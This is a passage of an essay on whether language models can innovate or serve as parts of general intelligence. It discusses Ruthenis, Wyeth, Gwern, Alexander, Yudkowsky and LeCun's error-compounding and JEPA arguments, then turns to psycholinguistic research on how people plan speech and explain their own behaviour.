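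Ruthenis gives an example of what language models do instead. A user tells the model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it had almost certainly never seen that name for a variable. Ruthenis imagines that it already has a procedure for sums, with blanks for a variable's name and value, and fills them in. Above this could be a more abstract procedure for solving equations, and above that one for mathematical reasoning in general, with similar hierarchies for philosophy or physics. On this account, the model can fill the blanks with any content, but only training can add a new procedure. In psychologists' terms, the model would have a great deal of crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and methods) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to deal with the unfamiliar).

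Ruthenis admits that this is hard to test. A model that plays a newly invented game well may just know several similar games. Inventing a new field of science would be convincing, but a weak general intelligence would also fail that test. Ruthenis could offer only a feeling that the ideas of 2023 models were "stale". He also conceded that a large enough collection of procedures might eventually amount to general intelligence, though perhaps at ruinous cost.

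One reader thought any threshold of generality might be very low. Ruthenis had compared generality to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program given enough time and memory. Very simple systems have that property, and the reader suggested that AI might have crossed the corresponding threshold decades ago. The reader also observed that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art had each once seemed to require a general core, and that engineers had managed each without one. Ruthenis replied that if no such core existed, we would expect octopuses, for example, to do things that worked but that no human could understand. The reply suggests that people differ from other animals, but language and accumulated culture might explain the difference just as well.

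Reasoning models make it harder to defend the view that language models only follow fixed procedures. A model can define a term in its chain of thought and use it twenty lines later, which looks like extending its concepts, at least for a while. Ruthenis could say that defining a term is one more procedure with blanks, but it's not obvious why that description wouldn't also fit a mathematician.

### Where are the insights?

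Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of ideal artificial agents, made a much more testable claim in February 2025. Demski, a fellow researcher, quotes him as saying that language models "have never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in science, despite having memorised more than any person could. The memorisation strengthens his claim, because a person who had read everything in both chemistry and medicine would surely have noticed some useful connection between them.

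Demski asked for counterexamples and offered one himself, based on a rumour. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a language model for help. It suggested a plausible cause and a change to the set-up, and the change worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it came from the internet, but he searched and couldn't find it.

Other readers suggested candidates, but each met objections. An immunologist had been impressed by a model's idea for a cancer therapy, but nobody in the discussion knew whether it worked. Google's AI co-scientist had produced a hypothesis that matched a research team's unpublished result, but the team had already published a related finding and given it to the system. Two mathematicians and a colleague had written a paper with help from a model, which came up with an interesting conjecture and a neater proof of it. However, they had proved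 the result first and picked the model's proof out of many bad ones.

When pressed for his standard, Wyeth said he meant producing conceptual knowledge, and that proving any open conjecture would count unless someone had made up the conjecture for the purpose. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old geometry problem (Schneier on Security, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, 2026). By then, Wyeth had already said he had underestimated reasoning models.

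In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen tried to explain the lack of breakthroughs by language models when it still seemed to need explaining. Gwern names two things that researchers have and language models usually lack. The first is continual learning, since a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Gwern compares such a model to a person who cannot form new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. The second is background thinking. A researcher may have an idea about an unrelated subject while in the shower, whereas a language model runs only when someone gives it a prompt.

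Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop" to supply the second of these:

1. A program picks two items at random from a store of facts.
2. A language model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where they can form new pairs.

The loop depends on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to invent one. It would also waste a lot of work. A store of 10,000 facts contains about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million led to something worth keeping, checking them all would yield about 50 ideas, and each would add about 10,000 new pairs to check. Gwern guesses that the search could cost up to 20 times as much as the ordinary work, and few users would pay that for an occasional insight.

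The critic is the weak point, because if it accepts ideas that only sound profound, the program will save them and build on them. Gwern recognizes this danger and wonders whether results would need outside review before the program saved them.

### Four claims about novelty

People who say that language models can't innovate may mean that the models cannot produce anything new, cannot do so reliably, cannot recognise which new things matter, or cannot keep what they learn. Different evidence is relevant to each of these claims.

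The claim that **models cannot produce anything new** is false, because a model produced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture that nobody had published or put in the prompt. Some critics respond that the model must have recombined things it had read. If they would say this about any result, no observation could count against their view, and they are no longer making a claim about what models can do.

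To refute the claim that **models cannot do so reliably**, we would need a record that includes failures. Researchers would choose a set of open problems in advance, let the model try them all, and compare its success rate with that of human specialists given similar time. Reports of individual successes aren't enough, because people seldom report failed attempts. A count of total discoveries helps somewhat. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026, and that on two widely used projects, cURL and OpenSSL, most of the additional reports included a credit to AI. A few lucky guesses can't easily explain such a rise, but we still don't know how many attempts each success took.

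The claim that **models cannot recognise which new things matter** is harder to test. A model would have to choose its own questions, or pick the best of its own ideas, before any expert had seen them. If specialists later built on its choices about as often as on those of good researchers, the claim would be false. Solving someone else's problem is little evidence either way. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the First Proof challenge of February 2026, in which entrants had a week to get AI models to solve ten research-level questions, all supplied by the organisers. Gwern's essay opens with Picasso making the same complaint about computers, that they "can only give you answers."

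RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) also places the difficulty in finding a new result that is interesting and important. Producing a correct one isn't very hard, since anyone can chain together a few known facts. The commentary distinguishes computational discoveries, such as predicting how proteins fold, from conceptual ones, which give people an idea they can understand and build on. August Kekulé made a conceptual discovery when a daydream of a snake eating its tail led him to the ring structure of benzene. But RAND admits that what researchers find interesting depends partly on fashion and taste, so the experts judging a model's choices might disagree with one another.

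Readers can also see importance in a model's text that the model didn't put there. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical set of predictions about AI, includes tasks that invite this kind of reading in its list of things language models are good at. According to Schneier on Security in August 2026, AI's mathematical results were mostly counterexamples to existing conjectures or new uses of known techniques. This may already be out of date, because new results have been coming so quickly. In 2026, a commenter on *METR's 14h 50% Horizon Impacts the Economy More Than ASI*, a post about the length of task that AI can complete, wrote that new concepts still come only when "a determined human with a headache stares at a wall for 1,000 hours".

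Finally, suppose a model works out a new method. A month later, without the old conversation, it uses the method on a different problem and has become better at finding similar methods. That would refute the claim that **models cannot keep what they learn**. The result may depend on whether we judge the model alone or the system around it. An agent that saves the method to a file and reads it later has kept it in some sense, even if the model's parameters haven't changed. Gwern also points out that developers could use a long-established technique to keep training a model while people use it. Fixed parameters are therefore a choice about how to run a model, and a poor reason to think that language models can never learn this way.

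### Most people never discover anything

One objection to this view is that hardly anyone has made a scientific discovery. If general intelligence required one, most teachers, nurses and engineers would not have it. None of the main critics holds this position. Deutsch thinks every child who learns to speak has already shown creativity, because she has had to guess what people mean and correct her guesses. When a reader asked whether any humans have the general-intelligence property, Ruthenis answered, "Yes, ~all of them," but Ruthenis also agrees with Constantin that people aren't generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating. Chollet requires only that a skill be new to the learner.

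This answer weakens the argument against language models. If learning something new to oneself is enough, a lack of famous discoveries was never direct evidence that models weren't generally intelligent. Wyeth's comparison with a person who knew as much as a model does was still a fair reason for suspicion in early 2025, but the better test would be whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a new employee. Disproving an old conjecture doesn't show that a model can do this either, because it could disprove one and still fail to learn how a particular office files its invoices.

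Others reply that human thought is mostly recombination too. One reader who answered Demski described how a mathematician might try to generalise a result. She thinks of five half-formed ideas and drops four as trivial or wrong. The fifth also fails, but along the way she notices an interesting trick, so she follows that and forgets the original problem. Much of this looks like trial and error. Raemon's mathematician friend had said something similar about most people's thinking.

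A critic can accept all of this and say that the intelligence lies in knowing which four ideas to drop and noticing that the trick was worth following. The disagreement is then about whether models can judge new ideas, rather than whether they can produce them. Demski's reader imagined a partnership in which the model suggests many next steps and a human selects and develops the good ones. The reader thought both should get credit for any resulting insight, because they would be dividing up work that normally happens in one person's head. In such a partnership, the model would be a component in the ordinary sense, and the human would supply the judgement that these critics think the model lacks.

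## The views that a language model is more than a component, or the wrong one

Constantin, Buckner and even some of the critics who ask for innovation can accept a language model as one part of a general intelligence. Others reject the word "component", for opposite reasons. Some think a system that learned to predict text well enough would already be generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong place to start.

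### A predictor by training

People who doubt that language models think often call them "just next-token predictors". In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that this phrase describes how a model came to exist, and that what goes on inside it is another matter. He compares people and models level by level:

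| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution selects for survival and reproduction | A company wants a profitable product |
| Learning | The brain learns to predict its next sensory input | The model learns to predict the next token |
| What learning builds | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a model of the world too, with methods of its own |
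| Machinery underneath | Doughnut-shaped patterns in cells that track location | Helical patterns that track position in a line of text |

The second row relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections after each mistake. Knowing that tigers pounce helps someone who meets one predict what he is about to see and feel, so a brain that learns to predict also learns about tigers.

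Alexander argues that the goal of the process that shaped a mind need not appear in that mind's thoughts. Evolution shaped the brain for reproduction, but a girl adding numbers isn't thinking about reproduction. She isn't trying to predict her teacher's next word either, even if that is partly how she learned to add.

His best evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires counting the characters in the line. Using a separate feature for each position would take 100 features for a 100-character line, while a single feature that grew along the line would be too coarse. The model instead represents the count as a position along a helix in six dimensions, and compares it with the expected line length by rotating one curve against another. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction, but the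 mechanism is very different from a table of which token usually follows which.

The argument rests mainly on the comparison with evolution. If neuroscientists abandoned predictive coding, the second row would no longer hold, but evolution would still have shaped a celibate monk's brain for reproduction. Selection for reproduction produced both human brains and barnacles, so knowing what a process selects for tells us little about how intelligent its products are. Alexander rebuts a bad reason for dismissing language models and claims little more than that. He allows that some differences between brains and models may be important, and traces them to what each one learned to predict.

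### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the risks of advanced AI for more than two decades, argues that a model trained on human writing is not limited to the intelligence of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can demand more intelligence than writing it.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, and one line reads "8633, 89, 97". The author only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 before it can predict 89. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, a computer could still write the line easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer predict it in a reasonable time. Similarly, the researchers behind a scientific paper learned their results by running the experiment, whereas the model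 has to forecast them from the description of the method.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a less artificial example. A student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To reliably predict new answers of this kind, a model would have to be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

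These examples show that a model could keep lowering its training loss long after it had overtaken every author in its training data, but they don't show that training will get it that far. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument illustrated this with a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher. But a player who only guesses still wins a third of the time, and the difficulty of perfect play is no measure of how clever he is. A language model could likewise predict physics transcripts fairly well by learning how professors usually talk.

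*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) finds the same gap in the defence of language models based on the chain rule of probability. The rule guarantees that a suitable next-token predictor exists, but not that training will find it.

Yudkowsky's readers also argued about chess. A model trained only on human games would learn to predict a champion's moves, including his blunders, and one reader expected an ordinary chess engine to beat it easily. Another pointed out that written accounts often give the result before the moves. If the training data had that form, someone could begin a prompt by stating that White wins. The model might then play better than any human, but again only if it were good enough at prediction. Developers can address the problem more directly with reinforcement learning, which can reward a winning move whether or not any human would have played it.

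### Sequence learning and conversation

Alexander and Yudkowsky mostly argue against supposed limits on language models. Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, goes further and suggests that complex sequence learning and social interaction together "may be a sufficient basis for general intelligence". Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, based his case partly on conversations with LaMDA, the company's chatbot at the time.

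He told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", then asked what broke. LaMDA chose the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, it chose the violin. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on knowing which things are fragile, and he says no web page had described these particular accidents. In another conversation, Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them under a cushion. Asked where Alice would look for them, LaMDA answered the drawer. This is weaker evidence, because psychologists have used such stories for decades and the training data probably contained many of them.

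The social part of the argument is more original. Agüera y Arcas thinks that a good conversation requires each speaker to model the other, including the other's model of them. On this view, reasoning and planning are conversations with oneself, in which an inner storyteller proposes ideas and an inner critic objects. Language, reasoning, planning and social understanding seem to occur together in big-brained animals. He suspects that the ability to learn complex sequences makes the rest possible, and language models learn sequences very well.

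LaMDA had a crude inner critic, in that it generated about twenty candidate replies and the same model then filtered out the unsuitable ones. Agüera y Arcas admitted that this was only a small step and that longer work would need real deliberation and revision, which language models of 2022 did not do. Reasoning models now do a good deal of both, so his case looks stronger. If one network can both write the text and criticize it, the loop connecting the two steps adds very little, and most of the intelligence is in the model.

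Agüera y Arcas is right to say only "may," because big-brained animals have other things in common besides sequence learning, including bodies and years of practice at using them. He accepts that a body may help people learn faster, but he doesn't think intelligence requires one, and he expected developers to add images, sound and video to the training data anyway.

### Errors that accumulate

LeCun partly agrees with Alexander. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that a system could probably learn a model of the world by prediction, but most probably not by predicting words. He also compared a language model to a person who answers an easy question automatically while concentrating on something else. Constantin had said much the same about GPT-2. Others conclude that the language model needs a planner beside it, but LeCun wants most of the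 work to happen outside the language model.

One of his reasons is mathematical. Let e be the chance that any given token takes the answer outside the set of good answers. If this chance is the same for every token and independent of the other tokens, and the answer can never get back, then

P(an answer of n tokens is still good) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The probability falls quickly as answers get longer:

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
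|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Training can reduce the error rate e, but cutting it to a tenth only lets a model get about ten times as far before it fails. A model needs an error rate below about one in 14,000 tokens to have an even chance of finishing a 10,000-token answer without an error. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slides for a September 2025 seminar, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

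The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" in the 2024 interview. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) proposes testing the argument's assumptions by comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which errors are recoverable.

Suppose that a system which has gone wrong has a chance r of getting back on track at each token. The chance that it is on track at token n is then

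r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. Suppose instead that e is 1% and r is 10%, so an answer that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at the next token, and one that is off track has a 10% chance of getting back on. The probability that the answer is on track then levels off at about 91%, however long the text becomes. Errors are no longer independent, because the state of each token depends on the state of the last one. The values of e and r are invented, but any fixed r above zero keeps the probability from falling towards zero.

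The two formulas also measure different things. LeCun's gives the probability that every token is right, which matters if one wrong token ruins the answer. In a chain of thought, a model can write that 17 × 4 is 64, correct it to 68 and still reach the right answer, 408. Gwern made this objection in the LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*. If a model can write a wrong answer and then revise it, the probability of error rises and then falls, so it can't simply rise with length.

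Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every token has the same chance of error. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Most of the others are easy to predict from nearby words. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and no errors occur elsewhere, the whole answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% chance of error. But if the share of key tokens remained at 9%, a 10,000-token answer would be correct only about 0.01% of the time, so the decay would still be exponential. They therefore suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. That is plausible for a long report on one subject, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities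 in their formula on a single benchmark.

Language models don't automatically correct their errors either. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when someone else appears to have made it but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models often had the ability to correct themselves but didn't use it. *Reviser* (2026) gives a small model a delete action and plants wrong tokens in its text. The model deleted about 80% of the planted tokens that repeated one just before them, and about 31% of the others. A similar model without training in self-correction deleted none. Even the trained model made only local corrections, which are much easier than finding a false premise three pages earlier.

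A participant in the LessWrong discussion had a better version of LeCun's worry. As a model writes, its text gradually becomes less like the human text it learned from, so it has fewer relevant examples to draw on. Grammar should hold up, because the internet contains many small slips followed by correct sentences, but scientific reasoning should suffer more, because scientists rarely publish their failed attempts. This was a sensible prediction in 2023, but reinforcement learning has since given models practice at recovering from their own mistakes. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) and similar work still have to deal with early errors that spread through later reasoning. This problem is a reason to improve checking, but it doesn't show that the whole approach is doomed.

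### What text leaves out

LeCun's argument from sensory data doesn't depend on any of this. Even a model that never made a slip would, he thinks, have learned from the wrong material. In the 2024 interview he compared the training data of a language model with what a four-year-old has seen:

- The model reads about 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them.
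- The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, that comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much.

The ratio had fallen by the 2025 seminar, where LeCun's figures were 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model. Training sets had grown, and he was using a much lower rate for vision. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese version of his September 2026 keynote at a computer-vision conference, gives that rate as one byte a second for each of two million nerve fibres, a tenth of the earlier rate. He now says the two amounts are roughly equal, so he can no longer argue that children simply get more data.

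Counting bytes is not a very convincing way to compare visual data with text, because most of what reaches the eye in one second is the same as in the second before, whereas people have already condensed what they write down. Children born blind also receive no visual data and still become generally intelligent. LeCun could reply that touch carries a lot of information too, and he says its bandwidth is similar to that of vision.

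His better point is that people seldom write down basic facts about the physical world, because everyone already knows them. Babies learn in their first months that a hidden object still exists, and by about nine months they expect unsupported objects to fall. Lex Fridman objected in the interview that enough jokes about broken mugs would reveal how gravity works. LaMDA's answers about the violin partly support Fridman, since it had learned from text alone which of two things would break, but they don't show that it knew how to catch a falling mug.

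LeCun's main evidence is that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill a dishwasher almost without practice, but nobody can build a robot that learns these things as easily. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and calculus are easier for computers than things any animal can do. This evidence counts heavily against calling today's systems generally intelligent on Chollet's definition. It is less clear that it counts against language models as a component, because another part might supply the missing skills.

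### Planning without words

LeCun wants to build AI around a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The obvious way to train one is to have it predict the next frame of a video, as a language model predicts the next token. LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tried this for about ten years without getting good results. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same usefully for every possible image. If a camera pans across a room, the system may predict that a wall will appear, but it can't predict the pattern of the carpet.

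His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses two encoders. One turns a complete image or video into a set of numbers, and the other does the same for a version with parts missing. A predictor then estimates the first set of numbers from the second. Because the system never has to reproduce the pixels, it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as those of the carpet. The training has to prevent the encoders from giving every image the same numbers, because the predictions would then be always correct but useless.

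To answer a question, LeCun's proposed system would go through these steps:

1. An encoder turns the question into an abstract representation.
2. The system forms a first representation of an answer.
3. A cost function gives that answer a single number, which is near zero for a good answer and high for a bad one.
4. The system adjusts the representation repeatedly to lower the cost. This is the planning, and hard questions can get more of it than easy ones.
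5. A simple decoder turns the finished representation into text, token by token.

A robot would do something similar with actions, using the world model to predict where each sequence would lead. To travel from New York to Paris, it would first choose the means of transport and only later plan how to avoid people on the pavement.

LeCun keeps a token generator in step 5 but gives it a lesser role, since the thinking is over before the decoder starts. Dennett disliked this picture of speech, in which a finished message goes to a separate process that finds the words. LeCun believes it fits people, since someone bilingual can work out a mathematical idea before deciding whether to express it in French or English.

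He said in 2024 that language models "certainly can't plan" and just produce one token after another. Experiments that look for plans inside the models can test this claim. He also complained that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. In his 2026 keynote, he acknowledged that a chain of thought gets around this by using more tokens, but he still sees no reasoning in the production of a single token.

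Step 3 of the proposal also has a gap. When LeCun explained the cost function to Fridman, he set aside the question of how to train it. A system that can reliably tell good answers from bad ones already has much of the judgement that critics say language models lack. JEPA has had some success with video. According to PPC Land, the prediction error of one version rises sharply when objects in a video break the laws of physics. This is a promising sign of intuitive physics, though still far from general intelligence.

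LeCun has since left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist for 12 years, and raised a reported $1 billion to pursue the idea at a new company, AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In his September 2026 keynote he advised researchers to stop working on language models and said that text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence. He also rejected the term "general intelligence", on the grounds that even people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. He would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn, which is close to Chollet's view.

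LeCun's claims about what language models can't do have become narrower. In Seoul in October, he acknowledged that AI can prove mathematical theorems, while robots still struggle with housework (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). At the same event, he said that current AI replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are large exceptions, and proving a new theorem takes a good deal of reasoning, so it is hard to maintain that systems built on tokens can't reason at all. His claim that they don't understand the physical world is much easier to defend.

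Two days later, also in Seoul, the AMI Labs researcher Quentin Garrido proposed that robots use a world model to predict the results of their actions and a vision-language-action model to choose movements quickly (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). Engineers usually build vision-language-action models on top of a language model that has learned to take in images, so the language model would be a component of such a robot.

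## How people plan and produce speech

LeCun believes people work out a thought before they find words for it, whereas Dennett thinks the words can help form the thought. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people plan and produce speech by collecting slips of the tongue, timing how long people take to start talking and tracking where they look.

### From a message to sounds

*The ability to speak* (Levelt, 1995) divides speaking into stages, each of which does a fairly simple job. Levelt calls this a working model and admits that nobody has a complete theory. The model has still strongly influenced every cognitive model of speech production, according to *Grammatical Encoding for Speech Production* (Wheeldon and Konopka, 2023). Suppose a woman looks out of her window and says, "A dog is chasing the postman."

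| Stage | What she does |
|---|---|
| Forming a message | Decides to mention the chase, with the dog as chaser and the postman as target |
| Choosing words and grammar | Retrieves "dog", "chase" and "postman", makes "dog" the subject and adds "is" and "-ing" |
| Encoding sounds | Retrieves the sounds of the words and arranges them in syllables |
| Articulating | Moves her lungs, larynx and mouth to produce each syllable |

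The speaker chooses how to describe what she sees. She could call the man "the postman" or "my neighbour", and she could start with him instead of the dog. In one of Levelt's experiments, people described a path drawn on paper lying flat on a table. Two-thirds followed the path with their gaze and used words like "up" and "left". The others described the turns as if they were walking along it. For the same last stretch, the first group said "left" and the second said "right".

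To explain how a speaker then finds a word, Levelt's colleague Ardi Roelofs built a network model in which an active concept passes activation to the words linked to it. The concept of a dog strongly activates "dog". It also weakly activates "wolf", through features that the two animals share. At any moment,

P(selecting "dog") = activation of "dog" ÷ total activation of all words

Roelofs's model explains why a wrong word is usually close in meaning to the right one, as when someone says "Don't burn your toes" but means "fingers". The activation of words in the model, like Dennett's contest between words, resembles a language model's next-token probabilities. But the activation starts from a concept the speaker already wants to express, and a language model would have to form that concept for itself.

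Retrieving a word's sounds is a separate step from choosing the word. People take about 200 milliseconds longer to name a picture of a moth than one of a mouth, because "moth" is a rarer word. To find out whether the delay came from choosing the word or from finding its sounds, Levelt and a colleague tested rare words that sound the same as common ones, such as "wee" and "we". Participants produced the rare words as quickly as common words like "me", so the delay must come from finding the sounds. When a word is on the tip of the tongue, the speaker has chosen it and may know that it has three syllables but can't say it, which also suggests that the two steps are separate.

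### What speakers notice

Speakers are more aware of the beginning and end of this process than of the middle. According to Levelt, they give most of their attention to what they want to say, while the words usually come automatically. At the end, the finished plan for the sounds can appear as inner speech, and speakers also hear themselves talk. Levelt analysed about 1,000 spontaneous corrections, such as "left to pink – er, straight to pink". Speakers stopped as soon as they noticed a problem, sometimes in the middle of a word, but they still fitted the correction to the grammar of the interrupted sentence, following rules that few people could state.

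Even the planning that speakers attend to follows simple rules. Levelt asked people to describe networks of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. Speakers followed a connected path, took the simplest branch first whenever the path divided, and returned to the most recent fork at the end of a branch. A computer model of this procedure needed only a few lines. The procedure limits how much speakers have to remember, but it can make them skip dots if the pattern has separate parts. The participants knew that they were describing a pattern and had to remember which branches they hadn't yet covered, so their planning was at least partly conscious. But it was the researchers who worked out the rule, by studying the descriptions.

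### How far ahead people plan

Slips of the tongue are some of the oldest evidence that people plan speech ahead. One of Levelt's examples is "Seymour sliced the knife with a salami." The word "knife" came out three words early. People normally say two or three words a second, so the speaker had it ready at least a second ahead. "Salami" then filled the gap that "knife" had left. Someone who chose each word only to suit the words before it would have no reason to finish the sentence that way. In another recorded slip, "I'm not in the read for mooding", the speaker swapped "mood" and "read" but left "-ing" where it belonged. The grammatical frame was apparently ready before the words were in their places. But slips like these are rare, and they can't show how far ahead people plan in an ordinary sentence.

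To study how far ahead people plan a sentence, psychologists measure how long they take to start speaking. In experiments by Smith and Wheeldon (1999), people watched pictures move on a screen and described the movement. They took longer to begin "The dog and the hat move above the fork" than "The dog moves above the hat and the fork". The sentences use nearly the same words, but the slower one starts with a phrase that names two objects instead of one. The delay suggests that speakers prepare the whole first phrase before they start speaking.

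Sentence length matters less. In an earlier study that Wheeldon and Konopka describe, people were quicker to start "The circle moves up and the square moves up" than the shorter "The circle and the square move up". The number of words in the phrase doesn't fully explain the delay either. People take longer to start "The cone and the grape" than "The cone above the grape", according to *Assessing the Utility of Predicted Brain Age for Explaining Variability in Language*, which used this delay to measure planning in older adults.

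People can plan a phrase without having all its words ready. *Advance planning in written and spoken sentence production* reports that people plan the first phrase in both speech and writing, but don't have to retrieve any word beyond the first noun. *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* supports this. In its experiments, changing how closely the first noun in a series was related to the others affected both the delay before speaking and the speakers' brain responses, but doing the same with the second noun affected neither.

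A 1996 study by Antje Meyer found that speakers plan meaning further ahead than sound. Dutch speakers described pictures while they heard a distracting word. They started later if the word was related in meaning to either of the two nouns they were about to say, but a word related in sound had an effect only for the first noun. Speakers may therefore start with a rough idea of the whole sentence, the grammar of its first phrase, and the sounds of only a word or two.

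Eye movements are consistent with this account. Griffin and Bock (2000), in *What the Eyes Say About Speaking*, tracked people's gaze as they described drawings of simple events. At first, the speakers looked around the drawing in much the same way as people who only had to understand it, which suggests that they quickly grasped who was doing what to whom. They then turned to each person or thing less than a second before naming it. Someone describing the dog and the postman would take in the chase, look at the dog, and move on to the postman while still saying the first part of the sentence. But gaze is an imperfect measure of planning, because people can pick up some information about an object before they look straight at it.

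### Answering before the sum is finished

Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production*, gave people a task that takes more thought than describing a drawing. In their first experiment, 96 students added pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 21 + 26. One group said only the sum, another said "47 is the answer", and the third said "The answer is 47".

All three groups waited about 2.3 seconds on average before speaking, even though the third group could have done the sum while saying "The answer is". Harder sums made the wait longer across the groups. For example, students took 2,159 milliseconds to start when the right-hand digits were easy to add, and 2,433 when they were harder. Even the students who would say the number last had worked it out before they started speaking.

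In the second experiment, 50 students had to say "The answer is" followed by the sum. This time a bar on the screen shrank to nothing over two to four seconds, and the computer gave an unpleasant beep if they hadn't started speaking by then. On the same sums, the average delay before speaking fell from 2,281 milliseconds to 634, and 96% of the answers were still correct. That delay left very little time to prepare, since by the figures in *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999), just naming a clear picture can take nearly 600 milliseconds.

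The students with a deadline did some of the remaining work while they talked. They stretched the sentence from about 1.2 seconds to about 1.8, and took longer to say "The answer is" when the sum was harder. They still planned some of the answer before starting, since the delay before speaking was 621 milliseconds when the right-hand digits were easy to add and 647 when they were harder. In total, they spent about a second less waiting and talking than the students without a deadline.

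Ferreira and Swets conclude that planning ahead is partly a strategy. People can talk and calculate at the same time when they have to, but they prefer to work out more first, even though it takes longer overall. The deadline may not fully explain the faster start, because the second experiment also included easier sums and left the numbers on the screen while the students spoke. The delay before speaking also reflects mental arithmetic, not only sentence planning. That makes the experiment more useful here, since it tests whether people finish thinking before they start to talk. The students usually did, but under time pressure they did only part of their thinking first.

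Language affects the order in which people plan. French speakers, like English speakers, say the tens first in a number like 25, while Dutch speakers say "five and twenty". In a study that Ferreira and Swets describe, French speakers answered 21 + 4 about 56 milliseconds sooner than 4 + 21, and Dutch speakers were about 51 milliseconds quicker with the opposite order. When they typed the answer instead of saying it, both groups preferred 21 + 4.

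How far ahead people plan their speech varies. Konopka (2011), in *Planning ahead*, describes findings that range from one word to a whole clause. Wheeldon and Konopka add that the span depends on how fast people must speak, on their working memory and attention, and on the language; one study found a longer span for Russian than for English. Everyday speech probably involves a lot of last-second preparation, since speakers hesitate or say "um" about once every 20 words, often because the next part isn't ready.

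People often start a sentence before they have chosen all its words, but they usually know roughly what it will be about, and they prepare parts of it well before saying them. The argument that people speak without planning is therefore only partly right. Much of this planning is unconscious. Speakers don't notice that a harder sum has delayed the start of a sentence by 26 milliseconds, and few could say when they chose the word "postman".

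### Reasons that people give for their own behaviour

Speakers may give a confident account of their planning even if they can't observe most of it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of evidence that people often misreport the causes of what they do. In one of their own experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Some students learned "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to make them think of Tide, an American brand. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from about 10% to about 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

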